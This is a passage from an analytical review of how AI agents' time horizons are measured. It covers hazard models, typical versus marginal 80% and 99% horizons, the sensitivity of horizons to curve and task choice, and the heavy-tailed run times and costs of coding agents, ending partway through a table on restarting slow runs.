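To find the cause, Zhao gave the models lists with 48 entries but asked for only the first 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more values appeared to lower accuracy too. The loss from longer lists fits the suggestion by Raju and Netrapalli, whose arithmetic task Zhao adapted, that models attend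 slightly to irrelevant text. But Qwen3-8B also wrote 42% more when the lists were longer, so the experiments can't separate trouble finding the right entry from trouble with a longer chain of reasoning.

Risk also rose within runs, at least on some problems. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps of a problem right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the share of fully correct runs was 49.5 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the prefix assumption. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, the error rate dropped to about the level of an ordinary 24-step task.

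These results also show how final scores can mislead. Zhao analysed one experiment as if it were METR's data, with different problems at each length and only a pass or fail for each run, and estimated k at about 7.5. The same method applied to checkpoints within 48-step runs gave 4.2. The method sometimes overestimates k, so the size of the difference is unreliable. But in simulations where the prefix assumption held, a gap this clear in the same direction appeared only once in 240 trials.

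In the experiments, two small models did arithmetic, and longer tasks made the shared steps harder. This shows that the prefix assumption can fail and suggests the direction in which it may fail for agents. But small models doing arithmetic are very different from an agent repairing software, and nobody has yet run the same test on realistic agent tasks.

### METR's repeated runs

Zhao also applied the pass^2 comparison to METR's published runs. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard, though this doesn't rule out a decline. On METR's enlarged suite, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard, and the best estimates of k for the ten ranged from 1.3 to 2.8. GPT-5's estimate was 2.2, which means that two successes in a row on one-hour tasks are as common as single successes on 83-minute tasks.

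Other work that Zhao cites points the same way. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

The result for the enlarged suite is fragile, because the number of leading models with intervals entirely on the rising side fell from nine to zero when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people. Correlated runs are another concern, so Zhao compared runs started at different times, which removes the effect of a shared outage. Only five of the ten models had enough of these runs, and three of those five still showed a rising hazard. A direct test found no sign of extra correlation between runs started together, but it detects a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. The evidence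 was stronger on METR's original suite, where all five leading models showed a rising hazard in runs started at different times.

An anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, makes a stronger claim in its title, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*. Zhao, who learned of the paper after posting a first version of his own work, says it uses METR's repeated runs to estimate the distribution of frailty without assuming its shape. Its corrected values of k are also above 1.

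The same paper points out that if longer tasks are harder at every step, with the hazard multiplied by the task's length raised to a power b, final outcomes measure k + b instead of k. If b were 0.8, an agent with k = 0.6, whose risk falls during each task, would appear to have a k of 1.4. So the analyses of repeated runs remove the main argument for a falling hazard, but they can't establish a rising one. The apparent rise may mean that risk grows during a task, or that tasks which take people longer are harder per minute from the start.

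### Length as a rating

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers an explanation that doesn't use a hazard rate. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a particularly hard one. Hilton simplifies this by assuming that only the hardest subtask matters. A task's length then measures its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength.

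In Hilton's model, the task draws n_T random numbers and the agent draws n_M from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall,

success probability = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rate competitors. If n_T is proportional to the task's length, the formula gives METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. Like Ord's model, this model has one adjustable number for each agent, but it predicts the logistic shape exactly.

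Hilton checked the prediction against METR's original fits. The slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86, while the slope for people was 0.56. Errors in the human times would flatten the curves, which could explain why most slopes are below 1. Newer models fit the prediction less well. Zhao's fits to the enlarged suite give slopes of 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. Timing errors may again be part of the reason, since METR had timed people on very few of the longest tasks.

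Ord liked the idea of random difficulty but found it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. In a reply to Hilton, he proposed a gauntlet in which the agent must pass every subtask, with a random chance of passing each one. His constant-hazard model is the special case where all subtasks are equally hard, and a model in which only the hardest subtask matters is the opposite extreme. He described the constant hazard as a null hypothesis that he expected other models to outperform eventually. Hilton agreed that both models are incomplete, since Ord's leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors and his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest.

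Repeated runs reveal another gap in Hilton's model. If the task's numbers stay fixed while the agent draws new ones for each run, two runs on tasks at the agent's 50% horizon would both succeed a third of the time. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 imply that both would succeed about 44% of the time. The model could match that only if some of the agent's numbers also stayed the same between runs, which would mean that the agent has lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks.

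### What happens when a task is twice as long?

The table gives two probabilities for an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks. One is the probability that it completes a task from a different set of two-hour tasks. The other is the probability that it completes a one-hour task on which it had a 50% chance of success, after another hour of work is added to that task. In the two rows with unequal tasks, the spread of difficulty is chosen to produce the same average curve as a falling hazard with k = 0.6.

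| Explanation | Average success on two-hour tasks | Success on the extended task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, equal tasks | 25% | 25% |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6), equal tasks | 35% | 35% |
| Constant hazard, unequal tasks | 35% | 25% |
| Rising hazard (k = 2), unequal tasks | 35% | 6% |
| Hilton's model | 33% | 38% |

The 38% figure assumes that the extended task keeps its original difficulty values and draws an equal number of new ones. The added hour then matters only if it contains a subtask harder than the hardest so far. All the figures for the extended task depend on the prefix assumption. If the extra hour makes the first hour harder too, as in Zhao's experiments, the success rate will be lower than these figures.

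The explanations give nearly the same average success rate for two-hour tasks, except for a constant hazard with equal tasks, which METR's repeated runs rule out. An evaluator who needs only that average can therefore read it off the fitted curve without knowing which explanation is right. The curve is not enough for someone who plans to extend a particular task, because the chance of success on that task could be anywhere from 6% to 38%.

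The same uncertainty affects the decision to hand over work halfway. If risk falls because the agent has learned about the task, a fresh agent would lose that advantage. If risk is constant within each task and differs only between tasks, a fresh agent would do as well as the original. If risk rises because the context grows longer or errors accumulate, a fresh agent would do better, as Qwen3-8B did when it started again at step 25. But Zhao gave it the correct value to start from, whereas with a half-finished software project, someone would first have to check that the work so far was right.

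## How far do high-reliability horizons depend on the spread of task difficulty?

A 50% chance of success is seldom good enough for someone who wants to hand over a task, so METR reports 80% horizons as well as 50% horizons. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. At the task lengths where an agent succeeds this often, most of its failures may come from a minority of tasks that are unusually hard for their length. If so, high-reliability horizons depend heavily on how common such tasks are. Published estimates of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from less than a minute to more than 20 minutes.

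### Success on an average task and average success

Typical success is an agent's success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is the agent's success rate averaged over all tasks of that length, easy and hard. The two are easiest to compare in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50% chance is 0 logits, 80% is 1.39 and 95% is 2.94.

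Suppose an agent solves an hour-long task of average difficulty 80% of the time, and the difficulty of hour-long tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 logits. The agent's chance of success is 98.8% (4.39 logits) on a task one standard deviation easier than average and 17% (−1.61 logits) on a task one standard deviation harder. The easier task raises its chance by only 19 percentage points, because success can't exceed 100%, while the harder task lowers it by 63 points. Averaged over the whole bell curve, the agent's success rate is about 66%.

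To succeed on 80% of all tasks of a given length, this agent would have to solve a task of average difficulty 95% of the time. About 60% of its failures would then occur on the hardest sixth of the tasks.

The table applies this to the agent from the first section, which has a 50% horizon of two hours. It assumes a difficulty spread of 3 logits at every length, and that on tasks of average difficulty, the odds of success fall by a factor of 3.5 each time the length doubles.

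| Success rate | Length at which a task of average difficulty has this rate | Length at which all tasks together have this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 min | 1.3 min |
| 80% | 56 min | 24 min |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 4.3 hours | 10 hours |

The two columns agree at 50%, where the easier and harder tasks balance. On longer tasks the order reverses, because the agent still solves some unusually easy ones. A wide spread of difficulty therefore shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 20% horizon.

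### An exam for AI models

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both kinds of horizon from METR's results, using a method from educational testing. A student's percentage score on an exam depends on which questions the exam happened to include. Item-response models allow for this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In the standard two-parameter version,

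success probability = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function from the first section and a measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. Moss assumed that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and added a random amount for each task. METR's own formula has no such random term.

Moss expressed each task's difficulty as an equivalent time. If a ten-minute task is as hard for AI models as an average 50-minute task, its equivalent time is 50 minutes, or five times its length. In a comment on his post, he wrote that a sizable proportion of tasks had an equivalent time 22 times their length. That is a very wide spread compared with the worked case above, where one standard deviation of difficulty equals a factor of about five in length and only 3% of tasks would reach a factor of 22.

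For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26 apart, compared with 2.3 in the worked case. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss thinks the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because the typical horizon leaves out every task that is harder than average. The leading models in his analysis had a marginal horizon of about six minutes. This seemed rather short to him based on his own experience, but he was willing to believe it because models often need several rounds to get a task exactly right.

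The difference between the typical and marginal horizons matters less for forecasts than for decisions about what to delegate today. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated that horizons double every 4.3 months, so a factor of 26 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. He forecast that the typical 80% horizon will reach one month of work in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. Under the two accelerating trends he also fitted, the marginal horizon gets there 11 to 14 months after the typical one.

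### Which kind does METR report?

Moss's post describes METR's 80% horizon as roughly typical. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied in the comments that it is closer to marginal. METR's data at around one hour include every run on every task of about that length. The fitted curve therefore averages over easy and hard tasks without modelling their difficulty, and a wide spread of difficulty makes it flatter. In the worked case, the agent's curve has a slope β of 1.82 among tasks of equal difficulty for their length, but averaging over all the tasks gives almost the same 80% and 20% horizons as METR's formula with a slope of 0.86.

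Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description, but he also doubted that METR's horizon is marginal, since METR never explicitly averages over random differences in difficulty. Kwa and Barry have the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by the average success rate at each length, which makes it marginal, and any curve that fits those averages well will estimate it. The curve doesn't need a difficulty term to do this, though the logistic curve may still have the wrong shape.

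Moss's marginal horizons are much shorter than METR's horizons. For the latest model in Moss's original post, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave about 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal), while METR's gave 42 minutes. Kwa and Barry pointed to errors in the human times as a reason for the gap. METR has few timings for most tasks, and for some it has only an expert's guess. If the expert guesses one hour for a task that takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its estimated length. Moss's model treats the times as exact, so it counts such errors as differences in difficulty. Moss had acknowledged that this could affect his horizons.

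Barry had built a similar model, which also averages over difficulty but calculates horizons only for tasks that METR has timed. Its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

Timing errors probably explain only part of the disagreement. In a later note for METR, Barry estimated that 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. Errors of that size on every task would account for 1.9 logits of spread in the worked case. Because variances add, removing these errors would reduce the total spread from 3 logits to 2.3, and would lengthen the marginal 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about half an hour. But on Barry's estimate, only about one guess in 600 would be too low by a factor of 22. If many tasks have an equivalent time that far above their length, either they are much harder for AI models than for people, or Moss's model overestimates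 their difficulty.

Whether to count timing errors depends on how well the user knows the job's length. Someone who has seen skilled people do the job in an hour can ignore them. A manager who is guessing that it would take an hour may be wrong about both its length and its difficulty, so the estimate of the agent's chance of success should account for both.

### The choice of curve

In a March 2026 note, Barry examines how much METR's horizons change under other reasonable analyses. Most of the tests use Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured. METR's formula gave it a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

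The 50% and 80% horizons both depend heavily on very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail these, but agents occasionally do. Even a few failures on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% success make the fit much worse, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for them. Barry showed the effect by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This could only improve the agent's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

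METR's software had also been making the curves too flat because it mistakenly penalised steep slopes. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

Barry then tried 11 other ways of estimating the success curve. One used METR's formula but assumed that an agent fails at least one task in 200, however easy the tasks are. Another averaged the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of each length, without using a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

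Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion, finding that a shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds no information about how models differ beyond what the 50% horizon gives. The unusually low ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon may therefore be mostly noise.

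Barry also estimated how much timing errors distort the horizons. He added more random error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed as the error grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of zero to 60% in the 50% horizon or an increase of zero to 50% in the 80% horizon.

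His method assumes that errors on different tasks are independent. ErnestScribbler found that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

### The choice of tasks

Barry thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which reflect this selection, often extend a factor of two in each direction. When he removed METR's public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on the five public problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

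The choice of tasks can also change the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted the same formula to results on 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming and have a single number as the answer. They set each problem's human time at the geometric mean of its five fastest solution times. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours, and the three strongest models had 80% horizons between 1 and 1.35 hours, so the ratio for Opus 4.6 was only about three.

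This fits the idea that the spread of difficulty widens the gap, because the Project Euler problems resemble one another more than METR's tasks do. But the evidence is thin, since only three or four of the problems took people longer than any of the leading models' 50% horizons, and the 90% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

On some collections of tasks, human time may predict difficulty too poorly for a horizon to be informative. In his January note, Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price is only a rough substitute for human time, but Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship between human time and success across a broad range of economically relevant work. In the extreme case where length has no effect on success,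 an agent that succeeds on 75% of tasks has no 80% horizon, but if it improves to 85%, its 80% horizon becomes unlimited.

### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Something close to this happens within METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In their main model,

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect,

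where t is the human time and f is a smooth curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. The two effects are random, and allow some families of tasks, and some tasks within a family, to be harder than others of the same length. To find the success rate at a given length, they average over both effects.

The fitted curve rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. So a 15-minute task in METR's suite is, on average, barely harder for AI models than a 4-minute one. Raising a model's 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

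Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. The gains were mostly for older models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves were nearly the same as the old ones.

The flat stretch may still matter for the 80% horizons of stronger models. Suppose a model succeeds on 81% of two-minute tasks and 79% of 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is between two and 30 minutes, and an error of one percentage point could move it to either end. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimate of 15 minutes and Moss's of 21 minutes both fall in this stretch, and the estimate of 0.8 minutes falls just below it. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch, a small disagreement about the model's success rate could produce a large one about its horizon, though Moss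 thought the straight line was a decent approximation.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's 50% horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian had estimated themselves. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of models' relative ability, even where they are a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete.

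### Differences between kinds of work

Someone who knows what kind of work a task involves can often predict an agent's chance of success better than they could from the average for all tasks of that length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents in AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents needed no human help to complete an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

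These figures are evidence of a spread in difficulty at a given length only if the two kinds of task take people about equally long. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, so doubling the length divided the odds of success by about 1.6. The odds for monitoring tasks are 11 times those for serving code. At that rate, the coding tasks would have to be about 40 times as long to explain the whole gap. That is possible if a typical monitoring task takes ten minutes and a typical coding task most of a day. Otherwise, the kind of work must itself make a large difference.

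The mix of work in METR's tests is also changing. Nguyen and Fithian say METR's series ended in May 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues continued it that November with new tasks, some of which depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

Adding tasks like this to the rest could greatly change an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent always fails such tasks and they make up a quarter of the tasks at every length. Its average success rate can't exceed 75%, so it has no marginal 80% horizon, however reliable it is on the other tasks. The typical horizon might hardly change. A user who can recognise these tasks beforehand would do better with separate estimates for them and for the rest.

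### Why 99% horizons are so uncertain

The horizon is far more uncertain at 99%, because so few failures determine it. The table shows several curves that all give a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 104 seconds |
| Tasks with a spread of 3 logits, as in the worked case | 24 min | 79 seconds |
| METR's logistic formula, with β = 0.86 | 24 min | 34 seconds |
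| The same formula, with an extra 0.5% of failures at every length | 24 min | 16 seconds |
| Weibull curve, with k = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 seconds |
| METR's logistic formula, with an extra 1% of failures at every length | 23 min | none |

Three of the curves have the same 80% horizon to the nearest minute, but their 99% horizons range from 16 to 79 seconds. No realistic number of tests near the 50% and 80% horizons could distinguish them. The 99% horizons of the logistic and Weibull curves differ by a factor of nearly six. Ord reports a factor of twenty between the curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, with the Weibull giving the shorter horizon. He slightly favours the Weibull, although it fits a little worse, because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

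In the last row, an extra 1% failure rate removes the 99% horizon altogether but shortens the 80% horizon by only about a minute. The extra failures could come from agents that occasionally fail even trivial tasks, from tasks that are impossible for the agent, or from scoring mistakes. Barry cites research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100. Kwa gives the example of a benchmark on which broken tasks limit every model to 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

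Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require very short tasks, because all of the 99% horizons in the table are under two minutes. The shortest tasks in METR's suite are mostly single-step questions, and success on those is weak evidence about an agent that uses tools over many steps. METR also notes that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get.

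METR expects the true horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. They could well grow at the same rate even though nobody knows how long they are, as Moss's typical and marginal horizons do under exponential growth. But this requires the rarest failures to become less frequent along with the common ones. If an agent gets better at hard tasks but still fails 1% of easy ones, its 50% horizon will keep growing while its 99% horizon stays at zero.

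## How much do the slowest steps add to time and cost?

A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, so it can't be used to predict how long an agent will run or what the run will cost. Unlike a hard step, a slow step doesn't make the task fail, but it adds to both time and cost. If one step takes ten hours and the other 99 take a minute each, the slow step accounts for 86% of the run time.

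As in the invoice example, the expected length of a run is the number of steps times their mean duration, not their median. This holds even if the steps are not independent. If step times are lognormal, with a standard deviation of s on the natural-log scale, then

mean = median × exp(s²/2).

The mean is 1.6 times the median at s = 1 and 3.1 times at s = 1.5. If the median step takes one minute, a 100-step run at s = 1.5 would take more than five hours on average, while an evaluator who multiplied the median by the number of steps would predict 100 minutes.

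Long runs are more predictable than single steps if the steps are independent. At s = 1.5, the standard deviation of one step's duration is almost three times its mean, but the standard deviation of a 100-step total is only 29% of its mean. The variation doesn't average out this way when one cause, such as an overloaded server, slows every step in a run.

### Human time is a geometric mean

METR's human times are geometric means. If three people complete a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, METR multiplies the times and takes the cube root, which gives about 2.5 hours, while the arithmetic mean is about 3.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times for a task are roughly lognormal, and because it predicted agents' success better than the arithmetic mean did.

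For lognormal times, the geometric mean estimates the median. The median is reasonable for ranking tasks by length, but a budget should use the mean, which is higher. A manager who pays people by the hour for 100 jobs like the one above should expect to pay for about 370 hours, rather than the 250 implied by the median. Multiplying METR's human time by an hourly wage therefore underestimates the cost of human labor and makes agents look less competitive than they are.

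METR also leaves out failed attempts. Of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286, dropping failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Suppose a fourth person gives up on the task above after 8 hours. With that attempt left out, the estimate stays at 2.5 hours. If the person would eventually have finished, they would have taken more than 8 hours, and the geometric mean of all four times would be at least 3.4 hours.

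Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, which often have a failure rate above half among the people who try them. But many failures had little to do with a task's length. Some people lacked the right expertise or lost interest, and the payment scheme gave them a reason to give up early and move on to another task. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured lengths.

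### How long agents run and what they cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agent evaluations rarely report costs. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The most detailed figures on the spread of time and cost come from logs of everyday use.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A request is one instruction from the user and everything the agent does in response. A session is a series of requests that share a conversation history.

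| | Median | Mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per tool call | 0.3 s | 18.4 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
| Time per request | 38 s | 4.3 min | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Cost per request | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The mean tool call lasts about 60 times as long as the median one and longer than 90% of all calls. Calls longer than a minute make up 4% of all calls but 85% of total tool time. For a task with 100 calls, multiplying the median by 100 gives 30 seconds of tool time, but the average is about half an hour.

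A call can be slow without being a hard step for the agent. In Codex, about three quarters of the measured tool time came from a tool that sends input to a running program or waits for it to finish. Some calls also wait for the user to answer a question or approve a command.

Later steps also tend to cost more because the model rereads the conversation so far at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, a 200-step run involves about four times as much reading as a 100-step run. Providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently processed, but this rereading still made up 60% of the total cost in Zhu and colleagues' data. Unproductive steps therefore make later steps more expensive, and predicting the cost of a long run from the cost per step in short runs gives too low a figure. Agent software limits the growth by summarising the history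 when it gets too long, which happened in about 10% of sessions.

Zhu and colleagues call session lengths and tool times heavy-tailed, but quantiles like these only suggest a heavy tail. As a rough check, we can fit a lognormal distribution to the median and the 90% quantile, then compare its 99% quantile with the measured one. For time per request, the lognormal gives 42 minutes, close to the measured 44. For cost per session, it gives $166, compared with a measured $178. For cost per request, it gives about $12.50, but the measured value is $9.33, so the measured tail is somewhat thinner than the lognormal's.

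The lognormal thus describes the first 99% of requests and sessions fairly well, with s between about 1.6 and 2.4. What happens in the top 1% can't be determined from these quantiles. A Pareto tail through the 90% and 99% quantiles of session cost would have α = 0.9, and therefore no finite mean. The most expensive 1% of sessions must account for at least 18% of spending, because each cost $178 or more, and would account for about half if the lognormal held throughout.

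### Similar medians, different tails

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more users. It measures how long Claude Code works in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so an evaluator who tracked only typical turns would have missed the change.

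The medians in the two studies are close, at 38 and 45 seconds. But about one request in 100 lasted 44 minutes or more among Zhu and colleagues' developers, while only about one turn in 1,000 lasted that long across all Claude Code users in January. The developers' work was probably unusual, because they were researchers studying systems like these and also used Codex. A company that knows only its median can't safely assume that the rest of its distribution matches another group's.

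Session length is a poor measure of an agent's speed because it includes time the agent spends waiting for a person. Such waits made up 92% of session time in Zhu and colleagues' logs. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) found a median Claude Code session of 36 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes in *TraceLab*, but this gap may come mostly from how people worked.

Differences between users matter even more for a company's total bill. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th percentile, and the heaviest users were largely the same people from week to week. This spread reflects both how much work people gave to agents and how expensive each run was, so it doesn't show how run costs are distributed.

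### Slow tasks and slow runs

For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repair tasks. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many.

If token use within a task were lognormal, a twofold gap among four runs would correspond to an s of about 0.3, and the mean would be only 5% above the median. A 30-fold gap would almost never occur with so small a spread, so a few combinations of model and task must vary much more than the rest.

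Token use varied far more between tasks than between typical runs of the same task. Averaged over runs and models, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Bai and colleagues describe the distribution across tasks as having a heavy right tail, based on a plot.

These differences are hard to predict. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person were only weakly related to token use. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

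Within a task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as cost rose further. The most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which suggests that the agent was often repeating work without making progress.

Rabanser and colleagues include variation of this kind in their reliability measures. For each resource, such as time or cost, they divide the standard deviation over repeated runs by the mean. They average these ratios over the resources and compute

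resource consistency = exp(−average ratio),

so an agent that always uses the same resources scores 1. A small number of runs can make this score misleading. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes on 90% of its runs and 1,000 minutes on the other 10%. Its true score for time is 0.07, but five runs will include no slow one 59% of the time, and the agent will then get a perfect score.

### Limits that hide the slowest runs

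Most evaluators stop runs that go on too long. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user changes the code while the agent is working, allows 100 steps per run, or 500 for longer tasks. A run that reaches its limit is censored, meaning the evaluator knows that it would have taken longer than the limit, but not how much longer.

Suppose the earlier agent, which takes either 10 or 1,000 minutes, always succeeds in the end. Its average run takes 109 minutes. With a one-hour limit, an evaluator would record a 90% success rate and an average of 10 minutes for the completed runs. Counting each stopped run as 60 minutes raises the average only to 15 minutes, and the evaluator can't tell from the data how much longer the stopped runs needed.

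Survival analysis can use censored runs without treating the limit as their finishing time. It estimates the share of runs that finish by each time up to the limit. If the limit stops 10% of runs, the evaluator can estimate the median and other quantiles below 90%, but estimating the mean or the 99% quantile requires an assumption about the tail.

Whether a stopped run counts as a failure depends on the scoring. In a pilot for *CheckerBench* (2026), which asks agents to write programs that find bugs, 13 of the 300 selected runs hit their spending limit but had already produced work that passed. Failing every run that hit the limit would have rejected all 13. However these runs are scored, their recorded step counts are too low.

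Fixed limits can also distort the relationship between task length and success. Longer tasks need more steps, so more runs reach the limit, and the agent seems less reliable even if it only ran out of time. Repeating some of the stopped runs with a higher limit would show how large this effect is.

Users also limit how long turns run. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, hanging or excessive. Users therefore cut short roughly 1% of turns for these reasons. That is ten times the 0.1% of turns that ran longer than Anthropic's 99.9% quantile, so the longest turns could have been considerably longer if nobody had intervened.

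Averages over successful runs also leave out the cost of failed runs. In Bai and colleagues' study, all eight models solved 230 of the tasks and all eight failed another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed than on the tasks they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. If a successful run costs $1, a failed run costs $3 and half of all runs succeed, the average run costs $2. But each success costs $4 on average, because the user also pays for one failed run.

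### When restarting a slow run helps

In the 1990s, computer scientists studied a similar problem in programs that make random choices while searching for a solution, such as a workable timetable. Most runs finish quickly, but a bad early choice can leave the program searching a huge set of possibilities that contains no solution. As *Counting-Based Search* (2014) recounts, Gomes, Selman and Kautz showed in 1998 that a program can largely avoid these very long runs by stopping at a limit and starting again with new random choices.

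For the agent that takes 10 minutes or 1,000, restarting after 10 minutes cuts the average time from 109 minutes to 11. Each attempt costs 10 minutes and has a 90% chance of finishing, so the average is 10/0.9. In general, if T is the duration of a run and c is the limit,

average total time = (average of the smaller of T and c) / (probability that T is at most c).

The table applies this formula to lognormal times, using the best possible limit for each spread. All times are multiples of the median run.

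| Spread s | Average without restarts | Average with restarts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 | almost none |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 1.27 | 59% |

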